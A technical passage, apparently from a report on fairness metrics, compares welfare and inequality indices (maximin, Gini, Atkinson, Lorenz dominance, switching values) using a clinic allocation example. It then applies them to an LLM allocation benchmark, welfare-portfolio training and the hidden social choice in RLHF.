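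Harsanyi's main objection, published in 1975, was that maximin lets the smallest gain to the worst off outweigh any loss to everyone else. Suppose the clinic finds a sixth policy that gives one neighbourhood 7.9 and the other four 30 each. Maximin still selects D, which gives the worst-off neighbourhood 0.1 units more and the other four between 12 and 22 units less each. At ε = 2, the new policy has an EDE of 19.2, compared with 9.0 for D. Prioritarians mostly side with Harsanyi, because on the Priority View a large enough benefit to the better off can outweigh a small one to the worse off.

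Rawls answered that such cases would hardly arise in a just society, where changes that affect the best off tend to affect everyone else too. This is a weak defence for an optimiser, though it may be true of a society's institutions, because an optimiser searches through thousands of possible allocations and will find one where a gain for the worst off requires extreme losses for others, if it exists. Siddique and colleagues also warn that maximising the lowest utility often gives inefficient results, because it ignores everyone else's utility.

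Another problem with maximin is that it permits levelling down, though it doesn't reward it. If the clinic cuts the benefit to D's top neighbourhood from 18 to 8, the lowest benefit is still 8, so maximin treats the two allocations as tied.

Leximin removes this problem by comparing the lowest benefits first, then the second lowest if those are equal, and so on. D and the levelled-down version tie at 8 in the first four comparisons, and D ranks higher on the fifth, by 18 to 8. Leximin ranks the clinic's five policies the same way maximin does, because their lowest benefits all differ. Harsanyi's objection applies equally to leximin, since the other neighbourhoods affect the ranking only after an exact tie. If measurement error turns a tie at 8 into 8.00 against 8.01, the policy with 8.01 ranks higher regardless of the benefits to the other neighbourhoods.

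Absolute priority is easier to defend when the benefit is something people cannot do without, such as enough insulin to survive. Once every neighbourhood has enough, that reason for refusing any trade-off no longer applies. A developer could therefore require this minimum as a constraint and use a less extreme rule above it.

### The rules side by side

The table shows the choice that each rule makes among the clinic's five policies, and what someone has to believe to follow it.

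| Rule | Winner | Hidden judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Total or average benefit | A | A unit counts the same whoever gets it |
| Any inequality index alone | E | The size of the benefits does not matter |
| Average − λ × Gini | A if λ is below 22.7, E if it is above | Inequality has a fixed price, even if paying it leaves everyone worse off |
| Average × (1 − Gini) | A (9.68) | Only rank sets a person's weight, and the lowest never counts twice as much as the middle |
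| Generalized Gini, each weight half the one before | D (8.32) | Only rank sets a person's weight, and each step down doubles it |
| Average × (1 − Atkinson), ε = 2 | A (9.41) | Someone with half as much has four times the weight |
| Prioritarian sum, g(x) = −1/x | A (−0.532) | The same weights, because of how badly off people are and not because others have more |
| Maximin or leximin | D (8) | No gain to others can make up for any loss to the worst off |

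## Checking whether the ranking can flip

Before choosing an index, a developer can find out whether the choice matters for the policies at hand. The check needs only the benefit profiles and has three steps:

1. If two policies have the same total, compare their Lorenz curves.
2. If the totals differ, compare their generalized Lorenz curves, and drop every policy that another one beats.
3. For the policies that remain, find the value of ε, or of any other parameter, at which the winner changes.

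### Equal totals

A Lorenz curve plots the share of the total benefit that goes to the worst-off 20 per cent, the worst-off 40 per cent and so on. Perfect equality gives a straight diagonal, and inequality makes the curve sag below it. One profile Lorenz dominates another if its curve is nowhere below the other's and somewhere above it. When two policies have the same total, comparing running totals of benefit gives the same answer as comparing shares.

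| Policy | Lowest | Lowest two | Lowest three | Lowest four | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 14 | 26 | 42 | 70 |
| B | 3 | 14 | 26 | 38 | 50 |
| C | 5 | 13 | 23 | 35 | 50 |
| D | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 50 |
| E | 7 | 14 | 21 | 28 | 35 |

Among the three policies with a total of 50, every pair of curves crosses once. C is above B for the lowest neighbourhood and below B after that. D is above B for the lowest two neighbourhoods and above C for the lowest three.

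Atkinson proved in 1970 that if two profiles have the same average and one Lorenz dominates the other, every index that obeys the transfer principle ranks the dominant profile as more equal. Schwartz and Winship note that if the Lorenz curves cross, at least two such indices must disagree about which profile is more equal.

The first half of the theorem holds because a transfer to a worse-off person can only raise the curve. Moving 2 units in policy C from the highest neighbourhood to the lowest raises each of the first four running totals by 2, to 7, 15, 25 and 37. Conversely, whenever one curve lies above another, a series of such transfers turns the profile with the lower curve into the one with the higher curve. Each transfer reduces every index that obeys the principle, so all of these indices rank the two profiles the same way.

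The second half can be shown with two indices, each based on a different part of the curve. An index based on the share of the lowest two neighbourhoods ranks D as more equal, because they get 32 per cent of the total in D and 28 per cent in B. An index based on the share of the lowest four ranks B as more equal, because they get 64 per cent in D and 76 per cent in B. Neither index responds to transfers within the group it is based on, but adding a tiny multiple of the Gini to each fixes this without changing either ranking.

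The first half also applies to profiles with different totals or numbers of people, provided the index is unaffected by scale and population size. Every such index ranks E as the most equal of the clinic's policies and A as the least, so only the order of B, C and D can depend on the choice of index.

Indices that break the transfer principle can rank two distributions in the opposite order from their Lorenz curves, even when the curves don't cross. Schwartz and Winship give the example of nine people with $1 each and a tenth with $1 million. If the tenth gives half of that money to one of the others, the standard deviation of the logarithms, once a common measure of inequality, rises from 1.80 to 2.28.

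The theorem also assumes that people keep what they get. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) let people trade after they receive their goods, so the allocation affects prices. In one of their examples, a more unequal distribution of income leads to unambiguously higher welfare. A developer whose system hands out something tradable should therefore run the check on what people have after trading.

### Unequal totals

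A Lorenz curve shows only shares, so the clinic cannot use it to judge whether A's larger total makes up for its inequality. The generalized Lorenz curve accounts for the size of the benefits by multiplying the ordinary curve by the average benefit. For five neighbourhoods, its values are the running totals in the table divided by five.

Anthony Shorrocks proved in 1983 that one profile's generalized Lorenz curve is nowhere below another's exactly when every welfare function that rises with benefits and favours transfers to the worse off ranks the first profile at least as high as the second. These functions include the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) for every positive ε, prioritarian sums, and generalized Gini functions with positive, falling weights.

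A's running totals are never below B's. They are equal for the lowest two and the lowest three, and higher everywhere else. A therefore beats B under every one of these welfare functions, although B has about half A's Gini. Three steps lead from B to A:

- Move 1 unit from the second-lowest neighbourhood to the lowest. The profile changes from (3, 11, 12, 12, 12) to (4, 10, 12, 12, 12).
- Give 4 extra units to the fourth neighbourhood.
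- Give 16 extra units to the fifth.

The first step is a transfer to a worse-off neighbourhood, and the other two help somebody and hurt nobody. Anyone who prefers B to A must object to at least one of these steps, most likely the last, which makes the best-off neighbourhood much better off than the rest. An objective of the form μ − λG can represent that objection. It ranks B above A when λ is above about 25.5, but only because it then penalises some gains that hurt nobody.

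D beats E more simply, because every neighbourhood gets more under D. Nobody needs a view about transfers to accept that.

These two results also hold when the zero point changes, unlike many index rankings. Adding 10 to every benefit raises both policies' running totals by 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so the differences between corresponding totals stay the same.

The other eight pairs cross. The two that don't cross still rule out B and E, because A is better than B and D is better than E under any welfare function of this kind the clinic adopts. The clinic's choice is now between A, C and D.

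### Switching values

When two policies' curves cross, their ranking depends on the welfare function, and the switching value is the ε at which the ranking changes. One can find it by computing the EDE of both policies at several values of ε, then narrowing the interval in which the leader changes. At ε = 2.2, A leads D by 9.01 to 8.94. At ε = 2.3, D leads A by 8.91 to 8.82, and the switching value is about 2.25.

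| Pair | Ahead at lower ε | Switching value (approximate) | Ahead at higher ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D | C | 0.65 | D |
| A and D | A | 2.25 | D |
| B and E | B | 2.3 | E |
| A and C | A | 2.6 | C |
| A and E | A | 3.6 | E |
| C and E | C | 5.2 | E |

The top choice changes only at ε = 2.25, where A and D tie. The clinic should choose A below that value and D above it. In the leaky transfer, someone at ε = 2.25 would take a unit from one person to give to another with half as much, as long as at least 21 per cent of it arrived. Anyone who insists on a larger share should choose A. The switch between C and D at ε = 0.65 matters only if A is unavailable, for example because the budget is fixed at 50.

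B's rank relative to C and D doesn't change at any positive ε, although its curve crosses both of theirs. A crossing guarantees that some indices rank the two policies differently, but those indices may not belong to the family the developer is using. In the wider generalized entropy family, B becomes more equal than D when the parameter c rises above about 1.35, and more equal than C above about 2.3, but the Atkinson family doesn't include values of c that high.

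Schwartz and Winship state that two Lorenz curves that cross exactly once have a single switching value. In their data, India and the United States swap ranks at about 1.75. Curves that cross several times can have more than one switching value, so checking only the two ends of a range can miss a flip.

Checking only one or two values of ε can also miss a switch. Creedy (2019), in *The Atkinson Inequality Measure and Inequality Aversion*, takes eight people with incomes of 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 300, 500 and 1,000. Raising the third income from 20 to 25 reduces the Atkinson index at low values of ε but increases it above 3.9. Cutting the lowest income from 5 to 4 while raising the next from 10 to 15 also reduces the index at low values, but increases it above about 1.6. An analyst who tried only 0.5 and 1 would report that both changes reduce inequality.

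Rank-based welfare functions have switching values of their own. The extended Gini family has a parameter δ and gives the neighbourhood in place i, counting from the lowest, this weight:

wᵢ = ((n − i + 1)/n)^δ − ((n − i)/n)^δ

At δ = 2 this is the average times (1 − Gini), and higher values of δ give the bottom more weight. *Intersecting Lorenz curves and aversion to inverse downside inequality* (Chiu, 2020) shows that when two profiles have the same average and their curves cross once, there is a critical value of δ at which their ranking switches. An analyst who knows this value need not try many members of the family. For B and D it is about 2.1. A and D have different averages, but their ranking also switches only once, at about 2.8. The lowest neighbourhood then counts nearly three times as much as the middle one, compared with 1.8 times under the ordinary Gini.

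C never comes first at any value of ε or δ, but this doesn't justify dropping it. Suppose units of care up to 5, the minimum for safe treatment, count three times as much as units between 5 and 10, and units above 10 add almost nothing. C then scores 93, A and D score 92 each, B scores 89 and E scores 85. C wins because it is the only one of the three remaining policies that brings every neighbourhood up to 5 and three of them up to 10. A smooth one-parameter family cannot represent thresholds like these, so a developer who has reason to believe a threshold exists should test it directly.

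### What further principles can settle

The transfer principle leaves open how much each transfer should count. Economists have proposed stronger principles that compare transfers in different parts of the distribution, and each settles some crossings.

Shorrocks and James Foster proposed such a principle in 1987, building on earlier work by Kolm. Under this principle, a transfer across a fixed gap in benefit counts for more the lower down it happens, so moving a unit from someone at 8 to someone at 5 matters more than moving one from someone at 15 to someone at 12. If two profiles have the same average and their curves cross once, all indices that obey the principle rank the profile with the higher curve at the bottom as more equal whenever it also has the smaller variance. C is higher than B at the bottom and has a variance of 11.6 against 12.4, so C is more equal. D is higher at the bottom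 than B or C, but its variance is 16, so its comparisons with them stay open.

A second version fixes the number of people between giver and receiver instead of the gap in benefit. The test then uses the Gini instead of the variance. Chiu restates a result that Claudio Zoli proved in 1999. After a single crossing, all rank-based indices of this kind rank the profile that is higher at the bottom as more equal if its Gini is no larger than the other's. D is higher than C at the bottom and has the lower Gini, so all these indices rank D as more equal than C. D's Gini is slightly higher than B's, so the result doesn't settle which of those two is more equal.

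The opposite principle is equally consistent with the transfer principle. Aaberge and Mogstad (2010), in *Robust Inequality Comparisons*, contrast "upward" dominance, which adds up the area under the Lorenz curve from the bottom, with "downward" dominance, which adds it up from the top and gives more weight to transfers among the better off. Downward dominance ranks B as more equal than both C and D, because B's Lorenz curve is higher at the top and B has the lowest Gini.

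| A transfer counts for more | Test after a single crossing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower down, for the same gap in benefit | The profile higher at the bottom has no larger variance | C more equal than B |
| Lower down, for the same gap in rank | The profile higher at the bottom has no larger Gini | D more equal than C |
| Higher up, for the same gap in rank | The profile higher at the top has no larger Gini | B more equal than C and D |

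Accepting one of these principles rules out some familiar indices. The Gini, which weights outcomes only by rank, violates the first. The Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 satisfies the first but violates the second, because it ranks C as more equal than D.

The second principle also has an awkward consequence. If four people have 10, 11, 12 and 30, moving a small amount from the person with 11 to the person with 10 must reduce inequality more than moving the same amount from the person with 30 to the person with 12, because both transfers are between people one rank apart and the first happens lower in the ranking. The third principle avoids this but gives the least weight to the people at the bottom, which would be hard to defend for a clinic. It fits better where the worry is that a few users will take most of a shared resource.

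If one round of such a principle doesn't settle a comparison, an analyst can apply stronger versions of it. Rolf Aaberge's *Ranking intersecting Lorenz curves* (2009) sets out two sequences of increasingly strict criteria, one upward and one downward. At the limit, the upward sequence depends only on the share of the worst off, and the downward one only on the share of the best off. The upward limit ranks D first, then C, then B, because the worst-off neighbourhood gets 16 per cent in D and 6 per cent in B. The downward limit reverses that order, because the best-off neighbourhood gets 36 per cent in D and 24 per cent in B.

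Aaberge and Mogstad applied both sequences to the earnings of Norwegian men. The curve for 1970 dominated the curves for 2000 and 2005 outright, so inequality was higher in both later years by any index that obeys the transfer principle. But the curves for 1970 and 1990 crossed. The second upward criterion ranks 1970 as more equal, while the seventh downward criterion ranks 1990 as more equal.

Ranking 1970 as more equal than 1980 took at least the 22nd upward criterion, while the second downward criterion was enough for the opposite ranking. An extended Gini index that matches the 22nd upward criterion gives a man at the 30th percentile 1,640 times the weight of the median man, a weighting few people would accept for its own sake. How high a criterion a ranking needs therefore shows how extreme a value judgement it depends on.

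The same criteria work on generalized Lorenz curves, so they can also help choose between policies with different totals. The upward principle rules out C, because D now beats it, but doesn't rank A against D. The downward principle ranks A above both C and D. A developer who wants D must therefore not only give priority to transfers lower down but also say how much.

### How often curves cross

Lorenz curves for income usually cross. Among the twelve countries that Schwartz and Winship compared, using figures from the economist Simon Kuznets, 50 of the 66 pairs of curves cross. Great Britain dominates Mexico, for example, but crosses with the United States. Atkinson (2008) examined such cases in *More on the measurement of inequality*, a paper written in 1973. Chiu reports that in Atkinson's analysis of the Kuznets data, 24 per cent of the pairs do not cross, 71 per cent cross once and 5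 per cent cross more than once. *Weak orderings for intersecting Lorenz curves* also describes single crossings as the usual case in economic data, which makes the simple tests based on the Gini widely applicable.

A small change is enough to produce a crossing. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a World Bank textbook, starts with six people whose incomes are $4,000, $5,000, $6,000, $7,000, $14,000 and $16,000. It then transfers $600 from the poorest person and $500 from the fourth poorest to the second poorest. The Gini falls from 0.282 to 0.280, while the Atkinson index at ε = 1 rises from 0.127 to 0.132. An AI system that picks the option with the best score would act on even these tiny differences.

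Curves would never cross if incomes followed a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of incomes are normally distributed. Economists often use this distribution as an approximation. Creedy shows that the Atkinson index is then 1 − exp(−εσ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the logarithms, so the profile with the smaller variance is more equal at every ε. Real distributions depart from this shape where rules give many people the same income, as in the spike Creedy mentions in New Zealand incomes at the level of the state pension. An allocation system that guarantees a minimum or imposes a cap creates similar spikes. D, for example, gives four neighbourhoods exactly 8.

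Popular indices can agree even when the Lorenz curves cross. The Gini and moderate Atkinson indices rank Kuznets's twelve countries almost alike, although most of the curves cross. The Lorenz test is deliberately strict, so disagreement from even one extreme index is enough to fail it. A developer needs to compute switching values only when the curves cross.

### Sampling error

In practice, the clinic would estimate these numbers from a sample of patients, and errors in the estimates can create a crossing or hide one. A and B have the same running total for the lowest two neighbourhoods, 14. If the estimate for B's second-lowest neighbourhood is even 0.1 too high, B's running total there becomes 14.1, and the curves appear to cross although A is truly better. An error can also hide a real crossing. If the estimate for B's lowest neighbourhood is 5.5 instead of 3, B's running totals become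 5.5, 16.5, 28.5, 40.5 and 52.5, which are all above C's.

Statistical tests of dominance deal with this, but their results depend on which claim they assume. Some tests assume dominance and look for evidence against it. They may find none because the sample is small, so a failure to reject dominance is weak evidence that the curves don't cross. *Improved Nonparametric Bootstrap Tests of Lorenz Dominance* notes that existing tests of this type are often conservative, meaning they reject dominance less often than their stated error rate allows. It proposes a test that estimates where the two curves touch, then resamples the data to see how large a gap chance could produce.

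Other tests assume no dominance unless the data show otherwise. They are safer for a developer who wants to say that the index doesn't matter. They are also more demanding, because all Lorenz curves meet at both ends, where no sample can separate them, so the test has to leave out the extremes. Beach and Davidson (2025) give formulas for the sampling error of income shares and averages at different points of the distribution, and use them to test for Lorenz and generalized Lorenz dominance in Canadian census data.

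Aaberge and Mogstad left out the lowest and highest 1 per cent of incomes so that measurement error there would not produce false crossings. That is reasonable for a study of national trends. But in a system meant to protect the worst off, the lowest 1 per cent may be the people it exists for, so a developer should measure them better instead of removing them.

Switching values carry the same uncertainty. At ε = 2, A has an EDE of 9.41 and D has 9.00, so A ranks higher. If A's worst-off neighbourhood really gets 3.6 instead of 4, A's EDE falls to 8.94 and D ranks higher. A developer can resample the patients many times, recompute the switching value each time and see how widely it varies. The higher ε is, the more the result depends on the estimate for the lowest neighbourhood, so extra data would help most there.

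## Published AI results that depend on the index

The leaderboard by Shi and colleagues lists separate averages for equality and efficiency, so anyone can recalculate the ranking with a different formula and see whether the same model still ranks first.

### Rescoring a benchmark

In this test, a language model plays the mayor of a small town whose twelve members are smaller open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks are mathematics problems and questions that require combining information from several documents. A member earns a commission for every task it receives, even if its answer is wrong. Shi and colleagues grouped the tasks into 63 sets of 50 so that the same members tend to do well throughout a set. Giving those members most of the work raises both return on investment (ROI) and inequality.

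All 20 models that played the mayor date from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. The version that Shi and colleagues published in the 2026 Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference, also covers 20 models and reports the same main findings. The ranking is out of date, but other benchmarks could use the same formula:

Score = (1 − Gini)^k × ROI

The leaderboard uses k = 1, so halving the equality term has the same effect as halving ROI. At k = 2, it has the same effect as cutting ROI by 75 per cent, and at k = 0.5, by 29 per cent. The last three columns of the table show the results of applying the formula to the published averages.

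| Model | 1 − Gini | ROI | Published score | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 | 41.5 | 32.0 | 19.0 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 | 28.48 | 38.0 | 30.3 | 19.3 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.46 | 28.06 | 46.4 | 31.0 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 | 27.98 | 48.3 | 33.8 | 16.6 |

Claude Sonnet 4 leads all 20 models at k = 0.5, and Kimi-K2 leads at k = 2. DeepSeek-V3, the published winner, comes first only when k is between about 1.28 and 1.77. Hunyuan-TurboS leads when k is below about 0.08, where equality hardly counts. Some of these leads are small, and the leaderboard gives no margins of error, so Kimi-K2's lead of 19.3 to 19.0 at k = 2 may be due to chance.

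The order of averaging and multiplying also affects the ranking. At k = 1 the recalculated scores use the leaderboard's own formula, yet they put Claude Sonnet 4 first instead of fifth. This can happen if the published score multiplies equality by ROI in each run and then averages the results. For example, if a model has an equality term of 0.3 and an ROI of 100 in one run, and 0.7 and 40 in another, the products are 30 and 28, which average 29, but multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 70 = 35. The difference is large when a model gets its best returns in its most unequal runs. It is 5.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.9 for DeepSeek-V3.

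Multiplying within each run makes sense if every run is a separate community, because equality in one community doesn't help people in another. Averaging first makes more sense if the runs are a sample of one allocator's general behaviour. Shi and colleagues do not discuss the choice, although it determines which model ranks highest.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. In the detailed results for the persuasion experiments, the starting scores are 30.22 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 30.04 for DeepSeek-V3, which reverses their order on the leaderboard. DeepSeek-V3.1, which is second on the leaderboard, has an equality term of 0.531 on the leaderboard and 0.469 in the detailed results. These add up to 1, so the leaderboard figure is probably the Gini itself. DeepSeek-V3.1 would not rank first at any k with either value.

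Rescoring also assumes that the models would have made the same choices under a different index. The mayor sees the current ROI and Gini coefficient after each assignment, so the index can influence the allocations as well as the scores. A model shown the Atkinson index instead might have given more tasks to members who had received none. Models may also have different distributive preferences to begin with. *AI Alignment Via Power-Mean Elicitation* (Becquey, Cousins and colleagues, 2026) found such differences by asking language models to compare options.

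### Judging whether a prompt helped

The exponent also affects whether a developer could call an intervention a success or a failure. When the prompt offered Hunyuan-TurboS a reward for dividing tasks equally, its equality term rose from 0.449 to 0.624 and its ROI fell from 69.5 to 48.2. The published score fell slightly, from 28.1 to 27.6. Recalculating the score from the averages gives a rise from 14.0 to 18.8 at k = 2 but a fall from 46.5 to 38.1 at k = 0.5.

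Some results do not depend on k. Shi and colleagues also limited the models' explanations to one sentence, and equality fell in eight of the nine models tested. They concluded that models give more weight to efficiency and less to equality when they reason less. But ROI also fell in four of the eight, including Hunyuan-TurboS and GPT-4.1, so those four did worse at every positive k. This looks more like poor allocation than a change of values.

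### Simple rules that outscore the models

Shi and colleagues compared the models with simple rules that don't use a language model. One rule gives each task to whoever has received the fewest so far, and another chooses among the few members with the highest ROI.

| Allocator | 1 − Gini | ROI | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest tasks so far | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Highest ROI | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
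| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |

Both rules beat every model, and random choice beats 15 of the 20. A high leaderboard rank is therefore weak evidence that a model allocates well.

The rule that favours members with the highest ROI shows how much inequality the formula permits. Shi and colleagues do not state how many members it chooses among, but its equality term of 0.250 exactly matches three of the twelve sharing all the tasks equally. When m of n people share everything equally, the Gini is 1 − m/n, which is 0.75 here and leaves an equality term of 0.25. A rule that gives nine members nothing can still outscore every model because its ROI is more than twice DeepSeek-V3's.

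If nine members do get nothing, the score depends heavily on the choice of index. The Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 is 0.75, the same as the Gini, so using it would not change the score. At ε = 1 or above, the Atkinson index is 1 and the score is 0. The Theil index is ln 4, or about 1.39, which would make the score negative. The exponent k also has a large effect. At k = 0.5 the rule scores 61.1, well above any model, while at k = 2 it scores 7.6, about the same as GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model.

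The formula resembles a welfare function, the average times (1 − Gini), but its two terms measure different things. The equality term measures how evenly the members share tasks, while ROI measures how cheaply they produce correct answers. A wrong answer lowers ROI but still earns its author a commission, and the mayor can then give the same task to someone else, who earns another. The score therefore does not measure how well off the members are. To measure that, a developer needs to know how many tasks or how much commission each member received, and can then apply the dominance tests and switching values from the previous section.

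A similar problem arises when developers measure how evenly a recommender system spreads its recommendations over the available items. Two common measures are the Gini index and coverage, the share of items recommended at least once. Suppose one system shows five musicians 0, 25, 25, 25 and 25 times, and another shows them 5, 10, 15, 25 and 45 times. The first system is more equal by the Gini index, with a lower score (0.20 against 0.38). The second has higher coverage (100 per cent against 80 per cent) and is more equal by the Atkinson index at ε = 1 or above. Which system is fairer depends on whether the aim is to limit the most popular musician's advantage or to make sure that everyone gets some listeners.

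### Training on a welfare function

The AI Economist, a system that Salesforce researchers introduced in 2020, is an early example of training on a welfare function. It learned to set income taxes in a simulated economy whose inhabitants were also learning agents. One of its objectives multiplied total income by an equality term, 1 − Gini × n/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents. Another added up the agents' utilities, with weights inversely proportional to their incomes.

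With five agents, the first objective is a weighted sum of their incomes, with weights of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 from the poorest agent to the richest. Adding to the richest agent's income or destroying some of it doesn't change the objective, as long as that agent stays the richest. The second objective gives the richest agent a small weight, and an agent with half as much income gets twice the weight. The researchers reported improvements over standard tax schedules on both objectives. But a tax policy trained for one objective isn't necessarily the best for the other, so a developer has to choose between them or train for both.

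Training for every possible value of ε is impossible, but a few policies may be enough. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, give a method for building a portfolio, a short list of policies that includes a nearly optimal one for every ε from 0 to infinity. They write the welfare functions as power means. In terms of ε, the method works as follows:

1. Choose α, the share of the best achievable welfare that the portfolio must guarantee, for example 0.9.
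2. Start at ε = 1 + ln N / ln(1/α), where N is the number of people or groups, and train the best policy for this value. At such a high ε, the equally distributed equivalent (EDE) is close to the lowest benefit, so the policy also reaches at least α of the best welfare for every higher ε and for maximin.
3. Pick a lower ε and find the best EDE that any policy can reach there. If the current policy's EDE at the higher ε is already at least α times this, the policy is good enough for the whole range between the two values. If it is not, halve the range and try again.
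4. Train the best policy for the ε where the search stopped, add it to the portfolio, and continue down to ε = 0.

A single test in step 3 can cover a whole range of ε because lowering ε never lowers a policy's EDE. As ε falls towards the lower value, the current policy's EDE never falls, and the best achievable EDE cannot exceed the value already tested.

For the clinic, with N = 5 and α = 0.9, the method starts at ε = 16.3 and selects D. D remains good enough until ε falls to about 2, where the method adds A. No other policy beats A at any lower ε, so the portfolio contains only A and D. If the clinic had to commit to one policy before anyone chose an ε, D would be the safest by this standard, because its EDE is always at least 71 per cent of the best available, while A's falls towards 50 per cent as ε grows.

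This standard for a single policy involves a value judgement, because it gives a shortfall at ε = 16 the same importance as one at ε = 1. At ε = 16, someone with half as much benefit as another person gets about 65,000 times the weight, a view few people would hold. If the clinic can rule out values of ε above 2, it needs only A.

Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest possible reward to the smallest. This is because almost every new policy raises the best achievable EDE by a factor of at least 1/√α, and the total rise cannot exceed κ. With α = 0.9 and a tenfold range of rewards, there can be up to 45 policies. The theorem requires all rewards to be above zero, because κ would be infinite if somebody could end up with nothing, and the limit would not apply.

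### How much the choice of ε costs

In experiments, the portfolios were much smaller than the theorem allows. Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi serving four routes, simulated relief for twelve groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and data from ARMMAN's health programme. For each portfolio, they looked for the ε at which its best policy did worst relative to the best policy available for that ε.

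| Setting | One policy | Two policies | Three policies | Largest portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health programme | 0.924 | 0.982 | 0.982 | 1.000 (7 policies) |
| Disaster relief | 0.706 | 0.904 | 0.937 | 1.000 (5 policies) |
| Taxi | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.99 (10 policies) |

The first column shows how much could depend on ε in each setting. In the health programme, one well-chosen policy gave at least 92 per cent of the best achievable welfare at every ε tested. In the disaster simulation, the method's single policy gave as little as 71 per cent at some ε, about the same as D in the clinic.

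The health data covered 2,100 mothers over 12 weeks. Kim and colleagues chose from 200 policies they had already trained, each with a different reward function that a language model had written to express a priority such as helping older or poorer mothers. When they picked an ε at random and used the best policy for it, the guaranteed share averaged only 72 per cent. A developer who sets ε arbitrarily could therefore lose more than a quarter of the achievable welfare, as judged by someone who prefers a different ε.

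Policies with a high guaranteed share can still benefit different people. With α set to only 0.6, Kim and colleagues obtained three policies for the health programme that favoured different age and education groups. Two policies can have almost the same EDE while helping different mothers, because the EDE does not depend on who gets which amount. ARMMAN's staff would need to see the results for each group as well as the EDE before choosing.

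The guarantee also depends on finding the best policy for each ε, which reinforcement learning doesn't always do. In the taxi experiment, a portfolio of eight policies built with α = 0.9 reached only 0.87, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training. The method can also require many searches for a best policy, and it took 69 to build the portfolio of seven for the health programme. A version that needs fewer searches starts with ε = 0 and one very high ε, then repeatedly adds a value in the middle of the range where the portfolio seems weakest. It reached 0.990 with seven searches, but without the same guarantee.

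### What training from human feedback maximises

Developers of language models often make a distributive choice without writing down a welfare function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind of answer people prefer. The usual method pools all the comparisons and ignores who made them.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the pooled model gives each person the same average welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery picks one of the people who labelled answers and follows that person's choice. The proof assumes that each person's preferences depend linearly on a fixed set of features of the answers, and that the training questions are representative of those the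 model will face. If people choose consistently, the result depends on how many prefer each answer but not on how much it matters to them.

Suppose ten people use a model that can give short or detailed answers. Six get 2 units of benefit from a short answer and 1 from a detailed one. The other four get 1 from a short answer and 4 from a detailed one. The table shows how often the model should give detailed answers under different objectives, each calculated from every person's expected benefit.

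| Objective | Detailed answers | Each of the six | Each of the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled feedback | 40% | 1.6 | 2.2 | 18.4 |
| Total benefit | 100% | 1 | 4 | 22 |
| Nash welfare | 60% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 19.6 |
| Maximin | 25% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 17.5 |
| Average × (1 − Gini) | 25% | 1.75 | 1.75 | 17.5 |

Pooled feedback produces detailed answers 40 per cent of the time because four people in ten prefer them. This favours a majority with little at stake, so the total is lower than the 19 units that a coin toss would give. If the developer then trains the model to always give the more popular answer, all the answers will be short and the total will fall to 16.

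Nash welfare multiplies people's benefits together, so proportional changes are what matter. It is highest at 60 per cent, where giving slightly more detailed answers would make the six lose as much in total percentage terms as the four would gain. The maximin choice is 25 per cent, where everyone has the same benefit and any change would leave someone with less.

The welfare function based on the Gini gives the same result as maximin here, but for a different reason. While the order of the ten people stays the same, the function is a sum with fixed weights, so moving in one direction keeps improving the score until the order changes or the share of detailed answers reaches 0 or 100 per cent. The ordinary Gini weights give the lowest six people 84 per cent of the total weight. A generalized Gini function that gave them less than 75 per cent would favour detailed answers all the time. A small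 change to the weights can therefore move the model from 25 per cent detailed answers to 100 per cent, whereas Nash welfare favours a compromise.

Kim and colleagues cite separate proposals by other researchers to train language models on Nash welfare, alpha fairness and maximin, and note that such work usually takes the welfare function as given. A developer should compare these functions before training on one, because in the example the choice could give the same ten people detailed answers anywhere from a quarter of the time to always.

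Comparing strengths of preference is also difficult, because the statistical model Wojtowicz and colleagues use infers strength from how consistently a person chooses. Someone who cares a lot but answers carelessly will seem to care little, and will get less weight in the total. This also affects maximin and the Gini, because they depend on who is worse off. Nash welfare is unaffected, because doubling one person's scale doubles the product for every option and leaves the ranking the same. However, it still requires a zero point for each person, and every benefit must be above it.

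Ignoring strength of preference has one advantage. People who know that a system takes strength into account can gain by exaggerating. The lottery gives them no reason to, because a person's answers matter only when the lottery picks that person, and honest answers then serve that person best. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove this and also that the lottery can lose almost all of the achievable total in the worst case, when a few people have strong preferences and most others have weak opposing ones.

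### Who loses, and what a floor costs

Wojtowicz and colleagues measured these effects with Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries compared answers from language models. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had each made at least 20 comparisons. They defined a person's welfare as the benefit from the trained model minus the benefit from choosing between the two answers at random, so it is negative when choosing at random would serve that person better.

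Some people had negative welfare under all three main methods: maximising the total, pooling the feedback, and the lottery. Under each method, these are the people whose preferences conflict with the direction it gives the model. Wojtowicz and colleagues plot the distribution of welfare but do not state how many people had negative welfare. The lottery, which gives everyone an equal chance, achieved a total 26 per cent below the maximum. Pooled feedback approaches this lottery when people choose consistently and each labels an equal share of the questions, so 26 per cent is also a rough estimate of the shortfall from pooling.

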